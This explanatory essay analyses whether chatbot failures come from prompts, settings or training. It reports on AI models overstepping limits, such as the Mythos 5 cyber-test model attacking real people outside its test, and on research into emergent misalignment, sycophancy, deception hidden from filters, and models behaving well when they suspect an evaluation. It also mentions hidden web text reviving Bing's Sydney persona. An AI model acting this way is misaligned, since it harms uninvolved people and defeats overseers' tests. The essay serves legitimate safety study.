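Lawsuits often contain much more detail than research trials, including complete conversations, and they can uncover rare harms that a month-long study would miss. But because they start with people who suffered, they can't show how common such suffering is. They also leave out people who benefited. Brandon Estrella, who told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide, has no reason to sue, so a count of lawsuits would not include his experience.

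Some people who use a very popular chatbot will die by suicide even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone. To measure any effect, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who didn't use it, or who used a safer version. A transcript can show that a chatbot encouraged someone, which alone may justify changing the product, but not what the person would have done if the chatbot had refused to talk, urged them to call a friend, or never existed.

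KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* illustrates the difficulty. Charbel Habib believes ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son, Mathias, to think that a person of good character was bound to suffer. He said the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of his son's sessions. The count is striking, but it doesn't show who introduced the idea, or whether the chatbot was pressing it on Mathias or answering questions about it. The full conversations could settle those points, but they would leave out whatever else was happening in Mathias's life.

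The suit over Mathias is one of four private cases that began in San Francisco on the same day as the eight states' suits. As of 1 December 2026, families were still arguing there over whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible. Their cases could reveal internal test results, warnings from staff and the reasons for a launch date. Such records would be strong evidence of what the company knew and decided, but much weaker evidence of how often its product harmed people.

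Companies could answer that question better than anyone else. They could introduce a protective feature, such as a firm limit on very long sessions, to a random half of their users first, since it would be wrong to give people a version that seemed likely to hurt them. They could then compare the two groups' sleep, time spent with friends and crises over several months. If the feature cut the rate of some serious harm from 10 to 5 in every 10,000 users, a trial would need about 47,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. University researchers would struggle to recruit that many, whereas Meta routinely gives a tenth of its characters' traffic to a new version for a week to find out whether people send more messages.

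## Do prompts and settings cause failures or bring out what a model has learned?

After almost every chatbot failure, people argue over whether the company's latest change caused it or only brought out something the model had already learned. It helps to change one thing and leave everything else alone, as a randomised trial does.

### Two explanations for one failure

People who blame a prompt or setting change for a failure point to the timing. Grok stopped shielding Elon Musk from criticism in February 2025 after xAI deleted the instruction to do so, and as far as anyone knows, the weights stayed the same. If a failure appears and disappears with a setting, the setting seems enough to explain it.

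People who blame the model reply that an instruction can only draw on what a model has learned, and that a well-trained model would have responded differently. Goedecke argues in *Mecha-Hitler, Grok, and why it's so hard* that a base model learns many characters from human writing, that post-training selects some of them, and that the system prompt narrows the choice. Training towards one trait can bring related traits with it, which he thinks is why it is hard to make a model only slightly right-wing. He blamed the prompt for Grok's replies about white genocide. But Grok's praise of Hitler seemed to him too extreme for a prompt to produce, so he bet that it came from training on human ratings, probably with some help from the prompt.

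Both arguments are incomplete. The timing can show that a failure would not have happened without the change, but not that the same change would have caused it in another model. The argument about dispositions can become impossible to refute, because almost any model will write like a villain if a novelist asks it to, and someone could call that a disposition too. The argument is informative only if it includes a comparison between models, such as a prediction that Grok would respond worse than other chatbots to the same instructions and posts.

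### When a failure needs both causes

A *but-for cause* is anything without which an event would not have happened, and one event can have several. Suppose a car with worn tyres skids on a wet road and hits a wall. If it would have stopped in time on a dry road, the rain is a but-for cause. If it would also have stopped in time with new tyres, the worn tyres are a but-for cause too, so someone who blames the rain and someone who blames the tyres are both right.

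Chatbot failures can work the same way. In this example, a company can choose between two models and two prompts. Each cell gives the share of conversations that go wrong, using invented numbers.

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0% | 30% |
| Model B | 0% | 1% |

When the company runs model A with the new prompt, 30 of every 100 conversations go wrong. Restoring the old prompt would prevent all 30 failures, and keeping the new prompt but switching to model B would prevent 29. People who blame the prompt and people who blame the model can therefore each cite a change that would prevent nearly all the failures. The two effects add up to 59, more than the 30 failures that occurred, because most of the failures depended on both the new prompt and model A.

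One way to divide the 30 points is to start from model B with the old prompt, where the failure rate is 0, and change one thing at a time. If the company changes the prompt first, failures rise to 1 per cent, and changing the model then adds the other 29 points. If the company changes the model first, failures stay at 0, and the new prompt then adds all 30. Averaging the two orders gives the prompt (1 + 30) ÷ 2 = 15.5 points and the model (29 + 0) ÷ 2 = 14.5. Economists call this average the Shapley value.

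The result depends on the starting point the company uses for comparison, even though it looks precise. In the next table, the end point is always model A with the new prompt, and only the starting point changes.

| Starting point | Prompt's points | Model's points |
|---|---|---|
| Model B with the old prompt | 15.5 | 14.5 |
| A model that fails 20% of the time under the new prompt and never under the old one | 25 | 5 |
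| A model that fails exactly as often as A under both prompts | 30 | 0 |
| Model B with a different prompt, under which A fails 10% of the time and B never | 10.5 | 19.5 |

An engineer who asks what changed since yesterday is comparing model A with itself, and so attributes all 30 points to the prompt. A customer who tries both models with the new prompt will find a 29-point gap and attribute it to the model. Each comparison helps that person make a decision, but neither shows where the failure "really" began.

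The but-for test can also miss a cause. If two lines in a prompt would each produce the failure alone, deleting just one won't stop it, and an engineer who tests them separately will wrongly conclude that neither is a cause. Without the results of xAI's deletion tests, outsiders can't tell whether each of the three lines it blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts mattered or only some combination of them did.

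### The same questions, differently trained models

The best evidence that training alone can cause a broad failure comes from a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding requests in which the user didn't ask for insecure code but the assistant supplied it without warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the resulting model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This effect is called emergent misalignment, and some people suspected it in Grok.

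Betley's team kept the test questions the same and varied the training. The problem did not develop in a copy trained on secure code, or in one trained on the same insecure code but with users requesting it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. So the insecure code itself mattered less than what it implied about the character of an assistant that would provide it unasked.

The OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect after training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. Training on correct advice did not have this effect. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers also produced broad misalignment in o3-mini, a reasoning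 model. This result matters for commercial chatbots because a reward signal gives the model only a score, with no villainous text to imitate.

But the same researchers found much less broad misalignment when they trained models on flawed text that people had written. It appeared only if the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. So even if xAI did train Grok on the statements that Musk collected from X users, we can't tell from the experiments with synthetic data how large the effect would have been.

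Other teams have repeated the insecure-code experiment on more models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment scores fell in all four model families tested, two from OpenAI and two from Alibaba. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that, among models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, susceptibility varied with size and prior alignment. The better-aligned models lost more alignment, perhaps partly because they had more to lose. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before the harmful training helped predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards.

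Training therefore acts on an existing model much as a prompt does, and the result depends on both the training and the model it started from. Someone who traces a failure to "the model" can then ask which stage of its training mattered, but will again have to work out how much each stage contributed.

### The same model, different prompts

Dubiński and colleagues ran an experiment close to the two-by-two example. They trained GPT-4o on 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent ordinary helpful conversation, then asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would wish for. Without a system prompt, fewer than 0.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned. With a prompt that only told it to fill in a template and format its answer as Python code, 22.3 per cent were. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same coding prompt.

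Neither the training nor the prompt had much effect alone. If the original model also gave no misaligned answers without the prompt, the training and the prompt each account for about 11 points, averaged over the two orders of adding them. An ordinary safety test of the trained model, without the prompt, would have found almost no misaligned answers. Reading the prompt would not have revealed the problem either, because it was a harmless-looking formatting instruction.

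The prompt worked because it resembled the bad part of the training data. In another experiment, the team trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. GPT-4o then gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned a fishing trip instead. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. Prompts also affect models that misbehave without such cues. When GPT-4o was trained on insecure code alone, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with 65 per cent when the question looked like a coding task.

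In one test, the researchers trained copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that called the model a "malicious, evil assistant". This technique, *inoculation prompting*, prompts for the bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to adopt it generally. The researchers then tried several new system prompts, including one built from two of the instructions that xAI had blamed for Grok's July 2025 posts, on giving offence and on reflecting a post's tone.

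Misalignment was especially high under that prompt, but neither the original GPT-4.1 nor copies trained on secure code became misaligned under it. This is the closest thing to a published test of Grok's instructions on several models, and it shows that those lines don't turn every model hostile. It doesn't show that xAI had trained Grok badly, because all the models were variants of GPT-4.1 and answered standard questions, whereas Grok was replying to threads that already contained antisemitic jokes. The original GPT-4.1 might have done worse if it had been replying to those threads.

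Training can also give a prompt the opposite effect to the one its wording suggests. The team trained GPT-4.1 to give 90 harmless answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When they later used the same answer format with that instruction, the model almost always gave its name as Hitler. It also did so quite often with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", though results varied a great deal between copies of the model.

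These models had deliberately strange training, so they are a poor guide to how often commercial chatbots behave this way. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested user profiles on ordinary models, and the effect depended on the model there too. Profiles seemed to cause flattery in GPT-4o Mini but seemed harmless in Claude 4.6 Opus, so testing only one of them would have been misleading.

### Measuring a persona inside the model

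Behaviour tests show that prompts and training combine, but not how. Some researchers have looked for the answer in a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while it processes text. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as a way to find the pattern of activations that goes with a character trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in plain language, such as "sycophantic". It collects activations from answers that show the trait and from answers that don't, then subtracts one average from the other:

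persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it.

Researchers can then strengthen the trait by adding a positive multiple of this vector to the model's activations as it writes, or suppress it by adding a negative multiple. They can also monitor the model for changes in character by measuring how strongly the pattern appears, without changing the activations.

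Wang and colleagues used a related technique to compare GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice. One pattern, which they named the "toxic persona", was more active in the misaligned models. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers without any harmful training, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced their bad behaviour.

This supports part of what people mean when they say a failure was already in the model. The original GPT-4o contained a pattern that could produce a toxic character, although its normal answers were fine. But the experiment changed the model's activations directly, which users and operators can't do by typing, so it doesn't show that ordinary prompts would have brought the character out.

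A conversation alone can shift a persona, at least in some models. Understanding AI describes work by researchers in the Anthropic Fellows programme, who found a pattern in three open models, which they called the Assistant Axis, that was strong when the model acted as a typical assistant. In conversations with a simulated user about AI consciousness or depression, the pattern weakened and the models began to endorse the user's false beliefs. When the researchers strengthened the pattern, the models behaved like ordinary assistants again. The weights never changed, so the conversation caused the drift, though it could do so only because post-training had left the models able to drift.

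A company with access to its model's activations could use such measurements to investigate a failure. For example, xAI could have checked whether the three instructions it blamed activated a toxic pattern in Grok on their own or only in combination with hateful posts. It has not published such a measurement, and outsiders can't make one because they don't have the weights.

### An incident replayed with different information and models

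In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was measuring AI models' hacking skills when Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to attack real people uninvolved in the test. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted. The incident has given researchers a rare chance to vary both the model and its prompts and settings.

The settings mattered. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, as it normally did at the time, and that the test ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models. Mythos 5 could not have reached anyone outside without internet access, but having access did not always lead to failure. The model overstepped the limits of the test in only 9 of 43 runs.

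In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the most serious run in a simulation with no internet connection, starting just before the attack. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person outside the exercise. The model still attacked in every sample. But when the researchers asked it directly, about four additions were usually enough for it to answer that an attack would harm a real person and was not part of the task.

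They then added a section telling the model not to attack, and it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. This explicit prohibition stopped most of the attacks, although a large amount of information about the target had made no difference to the model's behaviour. A researcher who had tried only adding information would have concluded that the model's disposition fully explained the attacks.

The team also tested eight models on the same set of 100 other, similar simulated scenarios, with the same safeguards turned off. Mythos 5 took its attack to the final stage in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 32 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 8 per cent for Anthropic's older Opus 4.8, and zero for two others. Because all eight models were tested under the same conditions, these differences are strong evidence that the model matters.

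It is weaker evidence that the newer models are safer. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs. Later Anthropic models attacked far less, but they also suspected such a test much more often and may have behaved well for that reason. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret too, because in 89 per cent of runs the model stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

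AISI improved the security and monitoring of its tests and also studied the model's alignment. This response did not depend on deciding how much of the blame lay with the tests and how much with the model. AISI argued that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

### Which comparisons the chatbot episodes provide

None of the main chatbot episodes has a full set of comparisons. For each episode, the table lists the observed change and the most useful comparison still missing.

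| Episode | What changed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, February 2023 | Microsoft shortened conversations and restricted subjects | A more fully trained model with Bing's prompt, searches and users |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | OpenAI edited the prompt, then restored an earlier model | Counts of flattering answers from both models under both prompts |
| Grok, February 2025 | xAI removed an instruction that protected Musk | Another model with the same instruction |
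| Grok, May 2025 | Someone at xAI edited the prompt | The text of the edit, and other models' replies to it |
| Grok, July 2025 | xAI deleted instructions one by one in tests | Another model with the same instructions and threads |
| Grok's image editing, from December 2025 | X limited who could use it and where | The same feature with a model trained to refuse |
| Companion apps | Researchers varied the chatbot's reply to a goodbye | One app with different models, prompts or rewards |

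For Bing, the change in settings is good evidence that much of the hostility would not have happened without long conversations and certain subjects. The tendency remained in the model, because hidden text on a web page could still bring the Sydney persona back months later. The common comparison with ChatGPT, which was much calmer, can't show how much the training mattered, because the two had different models, prompts and access to search results.

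GPT-4o is the best evidence of a change in the weights, since its flattery grew while the instruction to match the user's vibe stayed the same. But the weights changed because OpenAI had altered the rewards. The but-for question therefore also applies to training: would the new model have flattered users as much if OpenAI had left out the thumbs-up signal?

Grok's behaviour in February 2025 is the easiest to attribute, because most models that follow their operator's instructions would probably have complied. If every available model fails equally often under a prompt, the averaging method attributes all the failures to the prompt, whichever model the company starts from. The prompt was probably responsible in May too, but without the text of that edit, we can't rule out that Grok handled a clumsy instruction unusually badly.

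The July posts are much closer to the worked example. xAI's deletions and the private chatbot's normal behaviour make it likely that the failure needed something specific to the public account. The GPT-4.1 results make it plausible that another model would have handled the same instructions better, but nobody has tested one on the same threads. Goedecke's guess about training could therefore be part of the explanation. If the private chatbot ran on the same weights, though, its normal behaviour is hard to reconcile with training being the whole explanation.

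The comparison matters less for the image feature because xAI controlled both the button and the model. Removing the button would have prevented the pictures of undressed strangers, and so would a model that reliably refused to make them, so xAI was responsible whichever one we call the cause. OpenAI was responsible for its chatbot for the same reason. Bing is different because OpenAI had built the model and Microsoft the product. There, the division between model and settings also affects which company could have prevented the failure.

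This question is hardest to answer for companion chatbots. De Freitas and colleagues' experiment shows how manipulative replies to goodbyes affect users, but not why an app produces them. In the deaths described in lawsuits, the outcome depends on the person's whole life as well as on the chatbot, and no one can test whether a different model would have changed it.

### When a setting becomes part of the next model

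Behaviour that a setting produces can also become a disposition of later models, because what a chatbot writes under that setting may become training data for its successor. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a harmless example. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language. OpenAI had also rewarded its models during training for fitting this personality, and the reward turned out to favour metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

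The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins in them. Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as ChatGPT's other responses. Anyone who compared answers with and without the Nerdy prompt would have had good reason to blame the prompt.

But the training records showed that the habit spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. As mentions of goblins became more common in answers written with that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without it, even though the reward applied only to the Nerdy ones. OpenAI then found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the example answers it had used to train GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress such mentions.

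This is good evidence that a reward tied to one setting can change a model's behaviour elsewhere. It is less clear how much the recycled answers contributed. OpenAI describes them as part of a feedback loop, but it did not report training a copy of GPT-5.5 without them.

Publicity could have a similar effect. Goedecke worries that reports of Grok's outbursts will enter training data and strengthen the association between Grok and "MechaHitler" so much that xAI might have to change Grok's name. Grok 4 encountered the MechaHitler meme through retrieval, which doesn't change the weights, so that case is not an example. The Llama model that could imitate Sydney had learned the character in training, but that doesn't mean it would behave that way by default.

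Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested how text about AI in the training data affects a model's behaviour. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and gave them questions in which an AI had to choose between a good and a bad action. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time. The rate was 31 per cent when the researchers filtered out most of the text about AI, 51 per cent when they added synthetic stories and articles about AIs behaving badly, and 9 per cent when they added similar material about AIs behaving well.

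What people write about AI can affect how a model behaves, though the evidence for harm is weaker than the evidence for benefit. The increase to 51 per cent did not carry over to questions that the added material didn't directly address. After post-training, the model trained on the bad examples did better than the one trained on ordinary text, although the researchers found other ways of adding such examples that had a lasting effect. The good examples helped on both sets of questions and still made a large difference after post-training.

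The added material also made up about 1 per cent of these models' training text. News coverage of a single chatbot would be a far smaller share of a commercial model's, though it might matter more if it used the model's own name. To test the effect, a company could train one copy of a model with the coverage of an earlier failure and one without it, then give both the same prompt. Neither Microsoft nor xAI has published such a comparison for Sydney or MechaHitler.

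## Which of these failures did researchers predict?

This section counts a text as predicting a failure if it appeared before the launch, explained what would cause the failure and described what people would see, because a company can't act on a warning that is late or vague. For example, a 2021 claim that a chatbot trained on users' clicks would praise their bad ideas would have predicted the GPT-4o episode, but a claim that AI would behave strangely would be too vague to count. Many warnings fall in between, describing a tendency without saying which product would show it or when. A company can use these to decide what to test for, but not to determine whether its next release will fail.

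The warnings that proved wrong also matter, because some of those that proved right may have done so by luck. If researchers publish 200 warnings and each has a 5 per cent chance of matching a later event by luck, about ten will look like successful predictions.

Two groups of researchers had reason to anticipate these failures. Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, often with far more powerful future systems in mind. Other researchers study the harms of existing systems and how people respond to machines that talk.

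### Training a model to win approval

In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Cotra (2021) compared training a model to an eight-year-old hiring a chief executive. The child has inherited a trillion-dollar company and has to choose an adult to run it, using only interviews and trial work. Some candidates are Saints, who want to help, some are Sycophants, who do whatever makes the child happy in the short term, and some are Schemers, who want the company for their own purposes. Any of them could pass a test the child thought up.

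Training has a similar weakness because there is usually more than one way to score well. If a network learns to recognise a shape from examples that are all red, its perfect score doesn't show whether it has learned the shape or the colour. When people reward a model for answers they approve of, a model that helps them and a model that pleases them can earn the same score, but when the people are mistaken, the model that pleases them scores higher.

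Cotra gives the example of a journalism model that is rewarded when many people read its articles, whether or not they are true. It may learn to invent exciting or infuriating stories. She expected people to notice and punish this sometimes, but was unsure whether punishment would make the model honest or only better at hiding its behaviour. The ticket-booking chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained in 2024 got better at hiding its lies once a filter caught the obvious ones.

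This is a fairly good prediction of the GPT-4o episode. Cotra made it more than three years earlier, attributed the problem to reliance on the approval of fallible people, and described models that please those people at their long-term expense. OpenAI's explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", closely resembles her description of a Sycophant. But she was writing about powerful future models, and she didn't predict that the problem would first attract wide attention when a chatbot praised an idea for a soggy cereal café. Her other examples were a financial adviser model that steers customers into Ponzi schemes and a biotechnology model that secretly releases germs so that it can cure the diseases they cause.

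The episode also doesn't confirm Cotra's account of what happens inside such a model. Her Sycophant single-mindedly pursues approval, but GPT-4o may have had no such goal, since training that makes flattering answers more probable is enough to explain what users saw. Cotra reported that more optimistic researchers expected models to act "largely out of habit", and a habit of flattery would have produced the same behavior.

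Some alignment researchers worried less about sycophants than about schemers. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* retells the hiring story and names schemers as its main concern. Still, by April 2025, experiments by Sharma and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues had made the warning about approval much more specific. OpenAI had not turned that warning into a release test. According to the newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company had told its testers to focus on tone and style but had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy.

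### A model that can play any character

According to *Simulator Theory*, a reference page on the idea, the pseudonymous writer janus published the essay *Simulators* on 2 September 2022. Bing Chat's outbursts came five months later. Scott Alexander's *Janus Simulators* explains that earlier writers had imagined AIs that pursue a goal on their own, AIs that carry out orders and AIs that answer questions. Janus argued that language models like GPT are none of these.

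Such a model has learned to predict how a text continues. It has to write like an angry character to continue a quarrel in a novel, and like a careful doctor to continue a medical leaflet. Janus compared the model to the laws of physics, which govern kind and cruel people without being kind or cruel themselves. A character in the text may have goals, but they belong to the character rather than the model, and they can end when the scene changes.

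This explains a good deal about Sydney, because when users argue with a character that has secret rules to guard, the most natural continuation is often a wounded or menacing reply. Mikhail Parakhin explained the long chats in much the same way. The idea also fits the later case in which a page of hidden text brought the persona back.

Janus's account is weaker as a prediction, because a model that can play any character is compatible with almost any behaviour. The account would also have fitted a Bing Chat that was always cheerful. To predict the failure, someone would have had to say which texts would bring out which character, for example that a chatbot would turn hostile when it read news reports about its own misbehaviour. The essay was about language models in general and made no such forecast about a search product.

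*Simulators* also mainly describes models before post-training, and ChatGPT's blandness showed how effective that training could be. A reader in January 2023 would have had good reason to ask how thoroughly Microsoft had post-trained its model, but no way to find out.

### Measured agreement and a quarrelsome chatbot

In December 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, which measured the tendencies of Anthropic's models using questions that other models had written. In the sycophancy test, a user gave a short biography and an opinion, then asked the model whether it agreed with a statement on that subject. In one example, Alice, a language researcher from California, thought recent work in her field was going well, and the model had to say whether most of that work was on the wrong track.

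Larger models agreed with the user much more often than smaller ones. *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size*, a 2023 post by the blogger nostalgebraist, points out that this hardly depended on how much RLHF a model had received. Even with none, the largest model repeated the user's view about 75 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Larger models were also more likely to say that they wanted to preserve themselves. Before RLHF, the two largest said so around 60 per cent of the time, and the smaller ones near 50.

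Two months later, Bing Chat told people that it wanted to be alive and threatened those it treated as attacking its rules. Perez and colleagues had measured one relevant tendency before the public saw it. But answering "yes" when asked whether it would object to being shut down is very different from threatening a student in Munich, and 60 per cent is only slightly above chance. The results also describe how a model answers when it plays an assistant, so they don't establish that the network itself has a fixed wish.

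The sycophancy result implied the opposite of what Bing Chat did. If a large model agrees with whatever its user believes, Bing Chat should have accepted a user's word that the year was 2023. Instead, it insisted the year was 2022 and demanded an apology. One possible defence of the result is that the test covered only the first answer to a polite stranger, and Bing Chat was usually polite at that point too. The test didn't cover what a model would do after a user had spent ten minutes telling it that it was wrong.

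The result may also have been specific to Anthropic's models. When nostalgebraist ran one of the same tests on OpenAI's base models, the original davinci agreed with the user 53.7 per cent of the time and the newer davinci-002 53.5 per cent, barely more than chance. Model size made no clear difference. Leo Gao of OpenAI then reported 56.7 per cent for the base version of GPT-4, on 1,000 questions. Bing ran on an early GPT-4, so if Microsoft had given that model little further training, there was no strong reason to expect Bing to agree with users.

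Perez suggested that the two studies might have counted agreement differently. The blogger reported that counting it Perez's way gave very similar results, and that changing the end of the prompt to match Anthropic's moved the figures by only a few points. Google's larger models also scored high on the test, so OpenAI's may have been the exception. The disagreement remains unexplained, but it shows that it was risky to predict how one company's chatbot would behave from another company's models.

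Some of OpenAI's post-trained models did agree with users. Text-davinci-002 was far more sycophantic than text-davinci-001, although OpenAI had trained neither with RLHF. This fits Yang and colleagues' later finding that training on example answers can teach a model to flatter before any preference training. Anyone looking for sycophancy only as an effect of RLHF would have started looking too late in the training.

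### ELIZA, Tay and the chatbots that answered harassment

Concern about people becoming attached to chatbots is much older than language models. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT built ELIZA, a program that matched patterns in what people typed and repeated their own words back to them. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of experts who signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development, recounts that people began to form intimate relationships with ELIZA. The tendency to credit a chatbot with human intelligence and feelings became known as the ELIZA effect.

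People confided in ELIZA even though it had no training, no memory of earlier visits and no company measuring how often they returned, so it was reasonable to expect them to confide in a far more fluent program. But no one could tell from ELIZA how many people would depend on such a program for years, or what would happen if a company profited from their dependence.

Microsoft had its own warning in March 2016, when it launched a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and soon shut it down for producing offensive language. Tay is a clear precedent for Grok, which praised Hitler on the same site nine years later after reading hostile posts. It is a less exact precedent for Microsoft's Bing Chat. Microsoft says it prepared Bing for the standard categories of harmful content, which fits the lesson of Tay, but those categories did not cover Bing's jealous and sulky replies.

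*#MeToo Alexa* (Cercas Curry and Rieser, 2018), a study of how chatbots respond to sexual harassment, is a closer precedent for Sydney. Chatbots trained on conversation data could seem flirtatious and sometimes answered with aggression. The researchers' own chatbot did the same even though they had trained it on "clean" data, and they concluded that biased data was not the cause.

That pairing of flirtation and aggression, published more than four years before Roose's conversation, closely resembles what Bing Chat did. It also casts some doubt on the idea that lurid fiction in the training text explains Sydney, since a far simpler chatbot behaved similarly after its makers had cleaned the data. The study predicted the circumstances less well than the behaviour. Its users were abusive, while Roose and von Hagen were provocative at most, and the chatbots of 2018 were too incoherent to spend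 an hour trying to break up a marriage.

### Human-like products that compete for attention

Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, sorted the dangers of chatbots into three kinds. A chatbot may produce harmful content itself, which they named the Tay effect. It may give dangerous advice in an emergency. Or it may agree with something harmful that the user has said, which they called the yea-sayer or ELIZA effect. (This is a different use of ELIZA's name from the one in *Why They're Worried*, which concerns how users see the program.)

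Harmful agreement is hard to catch because a reply such as "I agree with you!" can look harmless unless you also read the hateful message it answers. Dinan and colleagues cited Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which sympathised when a user said that women exaggerate their problems at work. They also warned of a chatbot agreeing with a user who talked about self-harm, and noted that people are unusually open with chatbots about their mental health.

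They even imagined a companion that always tells people what they most want to hear, although this strengthens an unhealthy addiction. They asked whether the law should treat it like a drug or let users decide for themselves. They also considered a companion that comforts millions of people and harms a handful, and observed that different ethical theories would judge it differently. People still disagree about GPT-4o in much the same way.

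The paper put some of the blame on developers, who often judged chatbots by how human or engaging they seemed, and on the usual measures, none of which took real-world safety into account. A 2022 workshop report for the US National Science Foundation, *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog*, drew on the paper and recommended judging chatbots by their social impact as well as by how engaging they were. Three of the paper's seven authors worked at Facebook, now Meta, but when Meta later trained its AI characters for engagement, it published no measure of sycophancy or dependence.

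Laura Weidinger and colleagues described similar risks in December 2021, in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. They expected people to trust a human-like chatbot too much, perhaps even to use it for psychotherapy. This could happen even when people know it is a program, because they still respond to it socially. In an invented exchange, a user says they are anxious and need therapy or a friend, and the chatbot claims to be a qualified therapist. The report also cites a real test from 2020, in which medical practitioners asked a chatbot based on GPT-3 whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves. The chatbot answered, "I think you should".

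The report's passage on recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or posts to show people, comes closest to predicting what later happened with companion chatbots. Research had linked these systems to excessive use, polarisation and lower well-being. Weidinger and colleagues reasoned that a chatbot might have similar effects if a company trained it to optimise the same measures. They noted that some studies had found recommenders promoting increasingly extreme material to hold attention, while others had found the opposite.

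In 2023, Chai published its method of choosing replies that kept people talking, and Meta began its own training cycle in January 2024. This was the mechanism that Weidinger and colleagues had described. It is less certain that the expected harm followed, because trials so far have found small or mixed effects. The 2021 report appropriately classed both over-reliance and the exploitation of users' trust as "anticipated" risks, whose likelihood needed further study.

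It also predicted that a human-like manner would shift blame from the developer to the chatbot. In 2025, journalists did report the Grok account's own explanations for its posts.

*Situating Vulnerability* (2026) argues that the harms of human-like chatbots go beyond the categories of the 2021 literature, because they come from a pattern of exchanges rather than one defective sentence. This describes many companion cases well, but it is a little unfair to Weidinger and colleagues, who had already written about over-reliance and excessive use. The earlier work lacked a practical way to test for such a pattern. Dinan and colleagues offered software that checked for particular errors early in development, but warned that passing those checks could not prove a chatbot safe.

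### Who expected an owner to edit a chatbot's politics?

In February 2025 an xAI employee told Grok to ignore sources that criticised Musk, and in May somebody made it talk about "white genocide". These works discussed the risk of political misuse, but mostly by people outside the company that develops the model.

Weidinger and colleagues discussed how malicious users might use a language model for censorship, for instance by having it search millions of messages for criticism of a government. They expected propagandists to use models to write disinformation. They also warned that whoever chooses the training text affects whose views a model repeats. This warning is the closest to what happened with Grok, but it concerns a lasting bias from the training data, whereas Grok was following an instruction that someone had typed at three in the morning.

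Dinan and colleagues supposed that an organisation might want its chatbot to avoid controversial opinions, or to have no opinions at all, to protect its reputation. That is a sensible assumption about most companies, but in July 2025 xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

Critics worried that Grok might follow its owner too well. Cotra's story doesn't cover this failure, because its victim is the child who owns the company, and the danger comes from an employee whose aims differ from the child's. Perez and colleagues had tested whether models sought the user's approval, but Grok 4 deferred to Musk when it looked up his opinions before giving its own.

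Other writers may well have predicted this kind of interference. Newspaper owners have long interfered with their editors, so the idea required no special knowledge of AI.

### The framing trap

Critics of model-centred analysis would expect such gaps. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) discusses attempts to make machine learning fair. It defines the framing trap as a failure to model the whole system in which people want a social standard, such as fairness, to hold.

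Their example is a program that estimates whether a defendant will miss a court hearing. Suppose it recommends release for 60 of every 100 defendants in each of two racial groups, and its makers guarantee this equality. The judge who makes the decisions follows every recommendation for one group but detains 15 of the 60 people recommended for release in the other. The court therefore releases 60 people from one group and 45 from the other. The guarantee doesn't prevent this because it covers only the program's recommendations, and anyone who tests the program will still find it fair.

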